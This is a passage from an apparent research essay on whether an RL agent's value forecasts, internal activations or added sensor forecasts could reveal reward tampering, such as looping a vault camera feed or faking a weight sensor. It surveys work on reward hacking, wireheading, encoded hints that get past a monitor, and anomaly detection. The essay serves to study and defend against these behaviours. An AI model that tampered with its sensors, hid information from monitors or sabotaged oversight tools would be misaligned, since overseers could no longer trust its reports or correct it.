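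The remedy in that work is to keep training the critic on the model's own recent attempts. This works for Game24 because a program can check whether an answer is correct. In the vault, the new training data would come from the camera, so retraining would correct the critic's mistakes about the picture without giving it any more information about the diamond.

Search does not always end this badly. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studied planners that pick robot movements using a scorer learned from preferences. Unlike a critic, this scorer estimates reward rather than return. In a task with a drawer, the scorer's estimate rose sharply as the true return fell. In a task with a window, searching harder improved the true return even though most of the states lay outside the scorer's training data.

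Ordinary accuracy tests didn't show which outcome to expect. One drawer scorer was right on 88 per cent of held-out comparisons, but its scores for the planner's proposals had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true reward. A scorer for a hopping robot had a correlation of 0.08 on the labelled data but 0.66 on the planner's proposals. An owner who tested a critic on nights without tampering would therefore learn little about its forecast for a loop.

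### Whether learned values follow reward at all

Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, and that people are wrong to expect trained agents to pursue reward. Suppose someone presses a reward button whenever an agent puts rubbish in a bin. Training then strengthens the agent's tendency to recognise rubbish and bin it. The agent may later work out what the button does, but training has not strengthened any decision to press it, so the agent has no obvious reason to start.

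Turner accepts that some algorithms would lead an agent to the button. Value iteration carries the value of a highly rewarded state back to every state from which the agent could reach it, so the agent heads there even from far away. But this guarantee depends on the algorithm covering all the possibilities, and a real agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

*Q-Learning Lab* (2026) includes a small teaching exercise in which a lack of exploration keeps value from spreading. An agent can fall into a nearby pit for a reward of 5 or walk further to a goal. Going to the goal is the better plan, worth 6.38 from the start against about 4.0 for the pit. The agent still ended in the pit in all ten runs, because the pit ended each episode before the agent could discover the goal, and the goal's higher value rarely reached the earlier states. Similarly, a critic might never learn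 the high value of a loop that the agent had hardly ever tried.

Turner's view gives some reason for hope about the vault. A guard that has only ever bolted doors might come to care about the diamond, in whatever sense agents care about things, and its critic might forecast a low value for losing it.

However, his argument is mainly about what the policy ends up pursuing, and in 2023 he added a note limiting it to model-free policy gradient methods, including PPO. The critic only forecasts reward, and in familiar situations its forecasts should track measured reward whatever the policy is pursuing.

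Turner is right that nothing forces the forecast to match the reward in unfamiliar situations, but nothing forces it to track the diamond either. He points out that if the goal in training is the only red object, training selects for reaching red objects just as strongly as for reaching the goal. On every night without tampering in the vault, the diamond was on the pedestal exactly when it was on the screen. A critic that relies on the real diamond and one that relies on the picture therefore fit those nights equally well, but they give opposite forecasts for the loop.

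Others dispute how widely Turner's argument applies. The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* cites a reply to Turner in which the writer Gwern argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. Agents that plan by search seem the hardest case for Turner, because they can choose the loop without a habit of looping if their critic scores it highly.

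Whether such an agent would refuse to seize control of its own reward, often called wireheading, depends on its present values. Some people hope it would refuse because it judges each plan by those values and not by the ones it would have afterwards. But if the current critic gives a high score to any future with a diamond on the screen, the agent will approve the loop even when judging by its present values. Most agents also keep updating the critic after the camera has stopped working.

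### Watching for a sudden rise

The owner could watch for sudden changes in the forecast instead of its level. The TD error, which drives the critic's updates, is large when an hour turns out much better than forecast.

Suppose a thief is at the door and the agent has never dealt with one successfully, so the critic forecasts 1.9. The agent then tries looping the camera feed. An hour later the diamond is still on the screen, the reward is 1, and the critic forecasts 10 because its forecast is based on the picture. The TD error is 1 + 0.9 × 10 − 1.9 = 8.1, which would be easy to notice. The comparison with other events below uses the forecast for a familiar plan just after the agent has chosen it.

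| Event | Forecast before | Reward plus discounted new forecast | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's first loop works | 1.9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| The agent's first use of the bolt works | 1.9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| The thief gives up for reasons of his own | 1.9 | 10 | 8.1 |
| A familiar loop works again | 9.9 | 10 | 0.1 |
| A familiar bolt holds again | 9.5 | 10 | 0.5 |

The alarm goes off for any novel success and for plain luck. The owner could screen out some of the luck by waiting to see whether the errors shrink. If thieves rarely give up, the critic keeps forecasting about 1.9, and each lucky escape produces another large error. When the agent has learned something, the errors shrink as the new plan becomes routine, but they shrink in the same way for the loop and the bolt. Once both plans are familiar, a successful bolt causes the larger error, because the bolt was more likely to fail and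 the critic's forecast for it was therefore lower.

The owner could still use a large rise during training as a cue to look closely at what the agent has just done. How much that helps depends on whether the owner can understand the plan, which is often impossible with the SmartVault's long strings of commands. There may also be no sudden rise. If the critic generalises well enough to forecast 9.9 for the first loop before the agent tries it, the TD error is 0.1 from the start.

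A sudden fall in forecast value can also be a false alarm, because a trained critic can be wrong. *Zero Collapse* (2026) examined an example in a simulated auction. Bids too low to win had a value of about 10, and a bid just above the winning threshold had a value of about 15, but the learned critic implied a drop at the threshold. An owner relying on that critic would have received a warning about a good bid.

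TRACE, a method for language models, is close to an early value forecast. It cuts the model's reasoning short, forces an answer, and checks how much reward that answer gets (*hacktrace*, 2026). A high reward after very little reasoning may mean that the model has found a shortcut, but it may also mean that the problem was easy, much as a forecast of 9.9 may mean that the agent has a good bolt.

### Changing what the agent learns from

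Uesato and colleagues had more success preventing tampering than detecting it. In their method, decoupled approval, the agent chooses two actions independently at each step. It carries out one, asks a supervisor to score the other, and learns only from the score. The score is meant to cover an action's long-term consequences, so the agent doesn't add up future scores.

To see why this helps, suppose the supervisor gives bolting a score of 1 and looping a score of 0, but a running loop adds 20 to whatever score the agent reads. An ordinary agent requests a score for the action it has just taken, so it reads 1 for bolting and 20 for looping, and learns to loop. Now suppose one coin toss decides which action the agent takes, and a separate toss decides which action it requests a score for. When it requests a score for bolting, it reads 21 if it has just looped the feed and 1 if it has bolted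 the door, an average of 11. When it requests a score for looping, it reads 20 or 0, an average of 10. The false 20 raises both averages by 10, so bolting still scores 1 higher than looping.

In the apple task, the policy-gradient version of decoupled approval tampered in 6 per cent of episodes, the same rate as the agent with true rewards, and collected an average return of 13.7. An otherwise identical agent that asked about its own actions tampered in 18 per cent. The Q-learning version tampered in 12 per cent of episodes with decoupling and 26 per cent without it.

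The owner would still learn little from the level of the forecasts, since 11 and 10 are both far above the true scores. Only the difference between them is right, and only if the tampering adds the same amount whichever action the agent asks about. Uesato and colleagues consider that assumption too strong for many real settings, and a loop that raised only the scores for looping would violate it. Their simulated supervisor also had unusually good information, because they built it from the Q-values of the agent trained on true rewards, whereas the SmartVault's owner cannot score plans that nobody understands.

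Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, is broadly similar. The agent considers only its next reward, plus an overseer's approval based on how useful the action will be later. Blocking the camera increases reward only several steps later, so the agent has no incentive to do it unless the overseer approves. In Camera Dropbox, PPO with this change learned to deliver a single box, even when training began from a policy that always blocked the camera. In the released data that Heath used, the hacking rate fell to zero and the agent behaved as intended in 99.9 per cent of cases.

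The approval in these runs was a value forecast. Farquhar and colleagues computed it from the intended reward, which adds 1 for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. They could do this because they had written the gridworld. Heath tried replacing this perfect approval with learned classifiers in small pilot runs. With the best classifier, the agent did not hack but behaved as intended only 11.9 per cent of the time, apparently because it had not learned the task.

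In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a language model had to summarise loan applications without revealing the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan from the summary. The data were biased so that knowing the nationality improved the score. When approval for a summary was based on how well a frozen copy of the model scored when deciding from it, the model learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries. That approval is a small value forecast based on measured reward, so hints that raised the score also raised approval.

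### Training without a critic

Some agents have no critic. Wong and colleagues trained their model with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several answers to the same prompt (16 in their runs) and each answer's reward is compared with the group's average. This average replaces the critic's forecast used in PPO, but it is available only after the answers are complete, so it can't be used to predict cheating. If the model cheats successfully in all 16 answers, the average is as high as it can be.

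Only some systems train a critic. GRPO, which is widely used for language models, does not use one, but Farquhar and colleagues trained a separate value estimator alongside their language models, and the 2026 work on Game24 relies on a critic throughout. An alarm based on value forecasts would at best cover the systems that have a critic.

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to log a critic's forecasts while an agent tampers with its sensors. The Game24 experiment is the closest, but its model was exploiting the critic itself. Work on detecting reward hacking tends to use other signals. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, one monitor reads the model's reasoning and answers at 16 points during training, and another also gets the answers' scores. So the claim that a trained critic would give a high forecast for familiar,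 successful tampering is inferred from how critics learn rather than measured directly. Camera Dropbox would be an easy place to test it, since its code is public. A researcher could train an agent there with PPO and record the critic's forecast just before and just after the box blocks the camera.

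## Whether the critic's internal state records the tampering

The critic is a neural network, and before it outputs a forecast of 9.9 for the looped feed, it turns the pictures and commands into thousands of intermediate numbers called activations. The activations might record the loop even though the forecast does not. An owner who could read that record could detect the loop without also flagging the better bolt.

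Christiano and colleagues argue that their predictor must hold such a record. In their main test case, the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of linked variables (one might be "the robber tampers with the camera") whose probabilities depend on one another. It fixes the variables it knows, the footage so far and the planned actions, and works out probabilities for the rest. Those probabilities have to reflect any tampering behind its forecast. Christiano and colleagues accept that real models reason in messier ways, but think such models probably do something similar, among other things.

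A critic has to get one number right instead of a whole video, and that weakens the argument.

### How much a critic has to know

Suppose a thief has reached the door. If the agent has done nothing and it is now too late, the return is 1.9. If the agent has thrown the bolt or looped the feed, the return is 10, assuming both plans work perfectly. Because the loop raises the return from 1.9 to 10, a critic that is right about all three situations must distinguish a looped feed from a working one, and to that extent it must know about the tampering.

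But the critic can make its forecast without distinguishing the loop from the bolt. It can compute one internal feature, roughly "the rewards are safe", which switches on when the agent has done either, and forecast 10 whenever the feature is on. Someone who found this feature would learn nothing more than they could from the forecast.

A video predictor is less able to take that shortcut than the critic, which assigns a value of 1 to both live and looped footage. A live camera shows the daylight changing, while a loop replays the light of an earlier day. People may not notice, but a predictor trained to match every pixel has to get the light right, so it needs to distinguish the two.

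The critic may not need even the single feature. An agent that always deals with thieves, whether by bolting or by looping, gets a return of 10 every night. Its critic could forecast 10 whatever its inputs and always be right. So as an agent gets better at collecting reward, its critic may need less information about how the agent does it.

### Reasons to keep the bolt and the loop apart

When the bolt and the loop yield the same reward in every hour, training does not push the critic to distinguish them. If the critic receives the agent's commands as inputs, its first layers still process different numbers in the two cases, and part of that difference may survive into later layers by accident. But training does nothing to preserve this trace or to give it a consistent form that an owner could look for.

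An accurate critic does have to distinguish the bolt from the loop when they differ in risk or timing. In the original example, the bolt is worth 9.5 and the loop 9.9, so the critic cannot treat them as the same situation. When the loop runs for only a day, its return falls from 9.2 at the start to 1.9 with two hours left. To forecast this, the critic has to track something like the time remaining, which it would not need to do for an ordinary bolt.

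Finding a countdown would be useful to the owner, although the critic needs it only for timing. The critic would need the same countdown for an electric bolt whose battery dies after 24 hours, and it could use one feature for both cases.

The owner is more likely to find a record of the tampering if the critic shares layers with the policy, as it does in many agents. To loop the feed, a policy has to find the camera cable, send the right commands in the right order and detect whether the loop has started. The shared layers must hold this information even if the forecast doesn't use it. They may lose it once the loop is running, though. The best action may then be to wait, just as it is after bolting the door, and the policy no longer needs a record of which of the two it did unless the loop has to be reset every morning.

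### What value training lets a model discard

In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020) worked out how much a model of the world can leave out and still be good for computing values. Their models give the reward and the probabilities of the next state for each state and action. An agent uses such a model to compute the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state, the same sum as in the critic's TD update. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of functions that assign values to states if this calculation gives the same result with both models for every policy and function in those sets.

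In the vault, "bolted" and "looped" are both worth 10. A wrong model might predict that the command to throw the bolt leads to "looped", when it actually leads to "bolted". The calculation gives 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 with either the true model or the wrong one, so an agent that uses its model only to compute this value function would never discover the mistake.

We can count how much freedom this leaves. With four states (thief at the door, bolted, looped, robbed) and two actions (bolt, loop), there are eight combinations of state and action. For each combination, the model assigns probabilities to the four possible next states. These add up to 1, so three of them are free, which makes 24 free numbers. Getting one value function right imposes one equation per combination and leaves 16 numbers free. Two more suitably different functions determine the rest. Grimm and colleagues prove a general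 bound of this form, and show that as the sets of policies and functions grow, the class of equivalent models shrinks until only the true model is left.

The true model belongs to the class at every stage, so value training allows a model to leave things out but doesn't require it to. Grimm and colleagues see this freedom as an advantage, because an agent with limited capacity can use it on what matters for the task. According to *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021), their result is that such models can disregard aspects of the environment unrelated to the task. When the task is to maximise measured reward and the camera is showing looped footage, the diamond's location can be one of those aspects.

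Bisimulation is a stricter standard for deciding which states an agent may merge. Two states are bisimilar if every action gives the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to bisimilar states. "Bolted" and "looped" are not bisimilar if the agent can reconnect the camera, because the camera would then show the diamond in "bolted" and an empty pedestal in "looped". A critic that forecasts only the return of the agent's usual policy can still merge them, since that policy never reconnects the camera.

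If the critic outputs Q-values, the owner can therefore check for tampering by looking up the value of reconnecting the camera. That value is 10 if the door is bolted and 0 if the feed is looped, assuming the agent can't restart the loop. The earlier proof that no threshold works does not cover this comparison, because the two situations lead to different rewards once the agent takes this unusual action.

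The trick may not work. The owner has to think of an action that would undo the tampering, which is difficult if she doesn't know how the agent tampers. The critic also has to be right about that action, even though the agent hardly ever takes it.

There is some evidence on the second point from MuZero, an agent that plans by searching in a learned model. This model is trained to predict rewards, values and the agent's own choices of action, but not to reproduce what the agent observes. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained MuZero agents on two control tasks and the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards the model predicted for sequences of actions with the rewards those actions produced. They found that the model was generally not accurate enough to evaluate policies, and that it became less accurate the more a policy differed from the one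 that had collected the training data. MuZero still works because its search favours familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. Reconnecting the camera is an unfamiliar action, so a model like MuZero's could easily be wrong about what would follow.

### What a capable agent has to know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned how its environment works. They show how to recover the environment's transition probabilities just by giving the agent different goals, such as reaching one state and then another, and watching what it does.

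The method relies on either-or goals. Suppose the agent succeeds if it presses the left button first and the bolt then holds at most k times in the next 100 attempts, or if it presses the right button first and the bolt then holds more than k times. If the bolt holds 95 per cent of the time, a capable agent presses the right button when k is 50 and the left button when k is 99. By trying every k, an observer finds the point near 95 where the agent switches, and so learns how reliable the bolt is without testing it.

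For a transition with probability P, the error in the recovered probability is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))),

where n is the number of sub-goals that the agent can handle in sequence and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With P = 0.95, n = 101 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.03. In an experiment with a random environment of 20 states and 5 actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with a low average error even though their agents failed completely at some of the goals.

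The paper connects the result to ELK because it suggests that people could extract a model of the world from an agent that understands the world better than they do. The extracted model also becomes more accurate as the agent becomes more capable, which is when people would need it most.

However, the SmartVault's guard does not meet the theorem's conditions. It has one goal, measured reward, where the theorem needs many. (A second theorem shows that agents concerned only with the immediate result of their next action need no model of the environment.) The first theorem also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which is false if a thief has carried off the diamond for good. It further assumes that the agent observes the full state of the environment, which would include the diamond.

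Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes the last of these assumptions. The extended theorem covers agents that see only part of the world and agents that choose actions at random. But the goals still refer to the real state of the world, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Cifuentes points out that the result changes if the goals refer to observations instead, because an agent could then be optimal without knowing the underlying world, most obviously when every state looks the same. Cifuentes leaves the question of which facts one could still recover for future work.

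The guard's goal is about the screen, because its reward depends on the picture. An agent that was reliably good at goals about both the real diamond and the screen would come much closer to meeting the theorem's conditions. But to train or even test an agent on goals about the real diamond, someone must be able to check the real diamond.

Richens and colleagues are also careful to claim only that the agent's policy encodes a model of the environment. Their theorem doesn't show whether the agent uses that model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense, and it doesn't cover a separate critic.

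### Training a probe

Training a probe is the direct way to look for a record of the tampering. A probe is a small model that predicts some fact about the situation from another model's activations.

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, tried something similar with agents that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. In each puzzle they painted one random empty tile blue, which had no effect on the game. They trained one network to predict the agent's next five moves and another to predict whether the agent would step on the blue tile in that time. Both networks received the current state and action, and the researchers tested whether adding the agent's internal state improved the predictions.

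Two of the agents, DRC and IMPALA, learn a policy alongside a critic and have no separate model of the world. Adding their activations gave moderately better predictions of their moves but no better predictions about the blue tile. Chung and colleagues think this is probably because the tile doesn't affect the reward, so the agent may leave it out of its internal representation. (The networks could already see the tile in the current state, so the activations may have recorded it without adding anything useful.)

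MuZero's internal state was more helpful. With access to its plans, the network got all five moves right in 87 per cent of cases, up from 40 per cent, and its predictions about the tile improved too. But Chung and colleagues had modified MuZero by also training its world model to reproduce the full state of the puzzle, so that it would represent more than the reward. In an example from a much smaller version of the world model, the blue tile had vanished from the predicted pictures.

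Once the camera is looping, the diamond's location, like the blue tile, makes no difference to the reward. An agent trained only on reward therefore has little need to track where the diamond is.

Even if the activations record the tampering, a probe needs labelled examples to learn which pattern to look for. The owner has reliable labels for bolted doors and for the loops that people caught. In the earlier example, people discover the clumsy loops four times in five, and these loops have a value of −14, compared with 9.5 for bolted doors. A probe can classify every training example correctly by reporting tampering whenever the critic's forecast is below 5. But it would then miss a loop that people discover one time in a hundred, because the critic's forecast for that loop is 9.7.

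Examples of subtle loops would train the probe better, but people who don't notice a loop will label it honest, as they would when training a reporter.

The owner can partly get round this by staging the tampering herself. If she loops the feed while standing next to the diamond, she knows the right label however good the loop is. The probe may then learn to recognise commands to the camera cable, which is useful. But staged examples cover only the tricks she already knows, so the probe could still miss others, such as a glass copy on the pedestal.

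A working probe also doesn't show where the knowledge was. Richens and colleagues note that the world model could be in the agent, in the probe or in the two together. A large enough probe might itself infer, from traces of the commands in the activations, that the feed must be looping. This matters to a researcher who wants to know what the critic represents, but an owner who only wants an alarm can use the probe either way.

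### Asking why the forecast is high

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, a follow-up to the 2021 report, proposes a method that needs no examples of tampering. The method finds the normal reason why a model predicts that the diamond will appear safe, then checks whether the same reason applies in each new case. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video, the picture stays the same, but the reason for it changes from light reflecting off a stable object to somebody having built a convincing replacement.

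ARC states the method for any model that outputs a single number, so we can apply it to a critic.

1. Collect trusted cases, here nights when the forecast was high and the owner has good reason to think that the diamond was safe.
2. Find an explanation, in terms of the critic's weights and inputs, of why the forecast was high on those nights.
3. When a new situation gets a high forecast, check how much of that forecast the explanation accounts for.
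4. Raise the alarm if it leaves too much unexplained.

The explanation in step 2 will usually combine several reasons, and the trusted set may contain a few undetected loops. ARC allows for this by choosing a small number ε larger than the share of trusted cases that could involve tampering. Any group of reasons that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the high forecasts counts as plausibly good. A new case passes only if every plausibly good group explains it.

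Suppose the owner sets ε at 1 per cent, and the high forecasts on trusted nights have the following reasons. She doesn't know which one is bad.

| Reason for the high forecast | Share when thieves are common | Share when thieves are rare |
|---|---|---|
| No thief came | 90% | 99.4% |
| The bolt stopped a thief | 9.9% | 0.5% |
| The agent looped the feed and nobody noticed | 0.1% | 0.1% |

When thieves are common, "no thief" and "bolt" together account for 99.9 per cent of the high forecasts, enough to form a plausibly good group. This group does not explain a new forecast that is high because of a loop, so the alarm rings. Any group without "bolt" accounts for at most 90.1 per cent, too little to qualify, so a new forecast that is high because of the bolt never sets off the alarm.

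When thieves are rare, "no thief" is a plausibly good group by itself. It does not explain the bolt, so the method flags a genuine defence. Lowering ε to 0.2 per cent fixes this, because the group then has to include the bolt. But no choice of ε helps with a defence that never occurred in the trusted set. ARC considers this a severe problem, since the method may flag a clever new way of stopping a thief as if it were sensor tampering.

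The method can work on a critic only if the critic computes its forecast differently in the two cases. That rules out a critic that receives only the current picture and one that always forecasts 10. The critic with a single "rewards are safe" feature is more promising. Its computation is the same from that feature onwards, but one set of earlier steps detects the bolt and another detects the loop. An explanation that traces the feature back to the inputs could therefore distinguish the two cases, even though a probe that reads only the feature could not.

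All of this depends on a usable notion of "explanation", which ARC did not have when it wrote the post. It was working on a formal account of heuristic arguments, which are weaker than proofs but still explain why a computation behaves as it does. Finding such explanations for a large network seemed even harder, and ARC thought there was a good chance it would be impossible.

ARC also hoped to exploit the specificity of predicted video, in which millions of pixels have to form a diamond and several cameras have to show it consistently from different angles. A single high number from a critic is much less specific, and many more mechanisms could produce it.

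### Tests on "quirky" language models

Researchers can test simpler versions of the idea without a theory of explanations, by checking whether a model's activations look unusual. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) did this in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* with two small language models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They trained the models to answer correctly when the prompt contained one of 16 names, such as Alice, and to use a faulty rule when it contained one of 16 others, such as Bob. They then trained detectors on normal activations, taken from easy questions with Alice-like names, and tested whether the detectors could pick out the Bob-like cases among harder questions with names not used in the detectors' training.

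Johnston and colleagues scored each detector by the chance that it ranks a random Bob-like case as more unusual than a random Alice-like one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. These are the average and best scores across detectors on four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
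| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |

The detectors did very well on arithmetic but sometimes no better than chance on other tasks, and none worked across all the models and tasks. Llama had learned the faulty rule for both populations and sentiment, so the detectors had something to detect in those tasks. The population task was an unusually hard test because, among the Alice-like cases, the right answer was always "true" for the easy questions and never "true" for the hard ones. Detection was generally worse on Llama, the more capable model, but with only two models this may not be a trend.

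Combining detectors did not help much. Most of the detectors that used activations did well on largely the same tasks, and adding a measurement of how much each part of the network affected the answer brought no improvement. Johnston and colleagues also tried a probe trained on labelled examples of true statements and common misconceptions. It scored only 0.64 on Mistral, which suggests some caution about relying on labels from one kind of error to catch another.

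On many questions the faulty rule happens to give the correct answer, so the model's output is the same for Alice and Bob. The detectors did about as well on these questions as on the others. One that measured how isolated a case's activations were from the trusted ones scored 0.84 on Mistral when the answers agreed and 0.81 when they differed. So a detector can find a difference in the activations even when the outputs are the same. This is encouraging for the vault, where a critic's forecast can be the same for the bolt and the loop.

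But keeping track of the name helped these models answer correctly in training, since Alice and Bob give different answers on other questions. Distinguishing the bolt from the loop would not help a critic in the same way if both always lead to the same reward. The Bob-like cases also had a visible cue in the prompt. When Johnston and colleagues increased the number of names on each side from one to 16, detection generally became harder, which suggests that the earlier detectors relied partly on the name.

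### One number to explain

A further objection in ARC's post applies most strongly to critics. When the bolt works, a chain of events leads to the high forecast: the bolt holds, the diamond stays safe, the camera shows it, and the agent receives its reward. The owner wants to pick out the second link, the diamond staying safe, but with a single sensor that reads "good", the method cannot distinguish that link from the others. If the trusted nights had no thieves, for example, "no thief came" fits the high forecasts as well as "the diamond is safe" does. ARC says the problem does not seem fixable with only one sensor.

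ARC's suggested remedy is to use two sensors, such as the camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. On trusted nights they agree because both depend on the diamond. If the agent uses a new kind of bolt, the diamond's safety still explains both readings, and therefore why they agree. If a robber loops the camera and puts a weight on the plate, each reading has a separate explanation, and the usual reason for their agreement is gone. The method can then flag the robbery without flagging the new bolt. ARC thought this plausible for simple kinds of explanation but had mostly set it aside until it knew more about how explanations would work.

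A critic has one output no matter how many sensors the vault contains. If the agent receives a reward of 1 only when the camera and the plate both look right, the critic forecasts the sum of those rewards, so there are no separate outputs to check for agreement. To use the remedy, the owner would have to train a separate forecast for each sensor.

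## Forecasting signals other than reward

The owner can train a forecast for each sensor the same way as the critic. TD learning works for any number that arrives every hour, so the reading from a pressure plate or a microphone can replace the reward.

### General value functions

A forecast of this kind is a general value function (GVF), and three choices define it. The cumulant, c, is the signal whose future values the forecast adds up. The policy, π, is the way of acting that the forecast assumes. The horizon, γ, sets how far ahead it looks. White (2015), in *Developing a predictive approach to knowledge*, defines a GVF as an expected discounted sum, which in the vault's notation is

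v(s; π, γ, c) = E[c₁ + γ₁c₂ + γ₁γ₂c₃ + … | start in s, follow π].

Here c₁ is the cumulant for the coming hour, and γ₁ is the forecast's weight, between 0 and 1, on everything after that hour. If every γ is 0.9 and the cumulant is the measured reward, the formula gives the critic's value function. The learning rule is the same, with c in place of r.

White treats 1 − γ as the chance that the return stops accumulating at each step. With γ fixed at 0.9, it accumulates for an average of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 hours, so a diamond that never leaves the screen gives a return of 10. The horizon can also depend on events. Suppose the diamond sits on a pressure plate, and the owner wants to forecast how many hours will pass before the plate reads empty. She sets the cumulant to 1 in every hour, and γ to 1 while the plate reads the diamond's weight and to 0 once it doesn't.

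A forecast can be about a policy other than the one the agent is following. In White's example, someone driving home can improve an estimate of how long it takes to reach the store, because the store is on the way. This is off-policy learning, which uses stretches of behaviour in which the agent happens to act as the other policy would.

### A robot with many forecasts

Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011) tried this in *Horde* on the Critterbot, a robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby objects. Horde is an architecture of many small learners, called demons. Each demon learns one GVF, and they all learn at once from the same stream of experience. The team ran thousands of demons in real time on laptops.

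One demon predicted how long the robot had before it hit an obstacle if it kept driving forward. Its cumulant was 1 at every time step of about 30 milliseconds, and the count ended when the front proximity sensor's reading passed a threshold. Another demon predicted how long the wheels would take to stop. Its predictions were accurate on carpet and adapted when the researchers suspended the robot in the air, and again when they put it on a wooden floor.

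Other demons learned policies as well as forecasts. While the robot spun at random for 100,000 steps, eight demons each learned a policy for maximising a different sensor reading, and all eight policies were close to the best possible. In a separate experiment, a demon used data from about eight and a half hours of random wandering to learn how to turn the robot round and drive it towards a light.

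The demon that forecast obstacles got information about walls only through the proximity sensor. If someone had held a piece of card in front of that sensor, the count would have stopped just as it did at a wall. If the demon had experienced this often enough, an accurate forecast would have accounted for the card.

### The same argument with another signal

White writes that "the cumulant may be any signal observable by the agent". The owner can choose from many signals, but they all come from readings, so the earlier four-step argument still applies with the cumulant in place of the measured reward. If tampering fakes the readings behind the cumulant, an accurate forecast looks the same as one for a safe diamond.

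The same proof applies to GVFs. If two situations lead to the same distribution of future readings, and the owner computes both the cumulant and the horizon from those readings, the GVF has the same value in both. Adding more forecasts doesn't change this, provided that all the readings they use have the same distribution in both situations. Horde also lets one demon use another's forecast as its cumulant, but this doesn't help distinguish the situations if both demons assume the agent's own policy. An accurate forecast equals, on average, the signal it forecasts, so adding up forecasts gives the same total on average as adding up the signals.

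However, the argument now concerns particular readings, and an agent that has faked the camera picture may not have faked the other sensor readings. The proof also assumes that the policy stays the same. Two situations that produce identical readings under the agent's usual policy can produce different ones if somebody does something unusual, such as walking into the vault.

### Adding a forecast of the weight

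Suppose the owner defines a weight signal that is 1 in each hour when the plate reads the diamond's weight and 0 otherwise. The reward still depends only on the camera. A second forecast, with the same policy and γ of 0.9, predicts the discounted sum of the weight signal.

If the bolt holds, the diamond stays on the plate, so bolting the door is worth 9.5 on both signals. If the agent loops the camera feed and does nothing else, the thief takes the diamond and the plate reads empty. The agent could also put an object of the same weight on the plate. We assume the plate would then register the diamond as present with probability 0.98.

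| Plan | Camera forecast | Weight forecast | Value by the real diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt the door | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Loop the feed | 9.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Loop the feed and place a matching weight | 9.9 | 9.8 | 0 |

The two forecasts clearly conflict in the second row. The critic could not distinguish the loop from the better bolt, but this conflict does, because a bolt that holds 99 per cent of the time gives 9.9 on both signals. In the third row, however, the forecasts agree to within 0.1, and the owner would probably attribute such a small gap to ordinary error.

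The weight forecast can fall before the owner would see any change on the plate. If the thief needs two hours to reach the pedestal, the plate reads normally for those two hours. During that time, the weight forecast is already down to 1.9, while the camera forecast is about 9.9. So the owner has two hours to call the police, as in the earlier example where the agent did nothing and the camera was working.

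Further training also improves the weight forecast during a loop, whereas it made the critic's forecast less useful. Suppose the forecaster wrongly predicts a weight of 10 while a loop is running, because on every previous night a diamond on the screen meant a diamond on the plate. The plate now reads empty, so each update lowers the forecast, which falls below 5 after 69 hours with the earlier step size. That is too late to save the first diamond, but what the forecaster has learned could help protect the next one.

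A cumulant can also combine readings. For example, the owner could forecast a signal that is 1 whenever the camera and the plate disagree. This forecast is 0 for the bolt, because both sensors depend on the same diamond. For the loop with a matching weight, if the two tricks fail independently, the chance that exactly one works is 0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 0.98 = 0.0296, so the forecast is about 0.3. That is a clearer sign of tampering than a gap of 0.1 between two large numbers, but a plate that sticks on about 3 per cent of honest nights would produce the same forecast.

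As long as the reward depends only on the camera, the agent gains nothing by placing the weight, because either version of the loop has a value of 9.9. This is the advantage of keeping a sensor out of the reward. If the owner also rewards the agent for the plate's reading, the agent has a reason to fake that reading.

### One value for each part of the reward

AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes proposed in 2021 that an agent should learn a separate value for each component of its reward. One reason he gave was that a single value does almost nothing to help people understand what a system is doing. For example, an AI that is thinking about its own thinking could be planning to sabotage the tools people use to monitor it, or it could be finding a more efficient way to reason that they would be happy with. In either case, a single value would show only that the AI rates the thought highly.

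Byrnes expects the reward for an advanced AI to be a sum of several parts that mean different things to its programmers, such as one for following yesterday's command and another for following last week's. In his proposal, the agent receives the parts separately and learns a value for each. To choose between options, it adds up the values for each option. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so if the agent learns the values accurately, it makes the same choices as it would if it learned a single value from the total reward. He guesses that this would require a few per cent more computation.

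Suppose half the reward in the vault comes from the camera and half from the plate. The table includes a worn bolt that holds only 49.5 per cent of the time.

| Plan | Camera part | Weight part | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working bolt | 4.75 | 4.75 | 9.5 |
| Worn bolt | 2.475 | 2.475 | 4.95 |
| Loop the feed | 4.95 | 0 | 4.95 |
| Loop the feed and place a matching weight | 4.95 | 4.9 | 9.85 |

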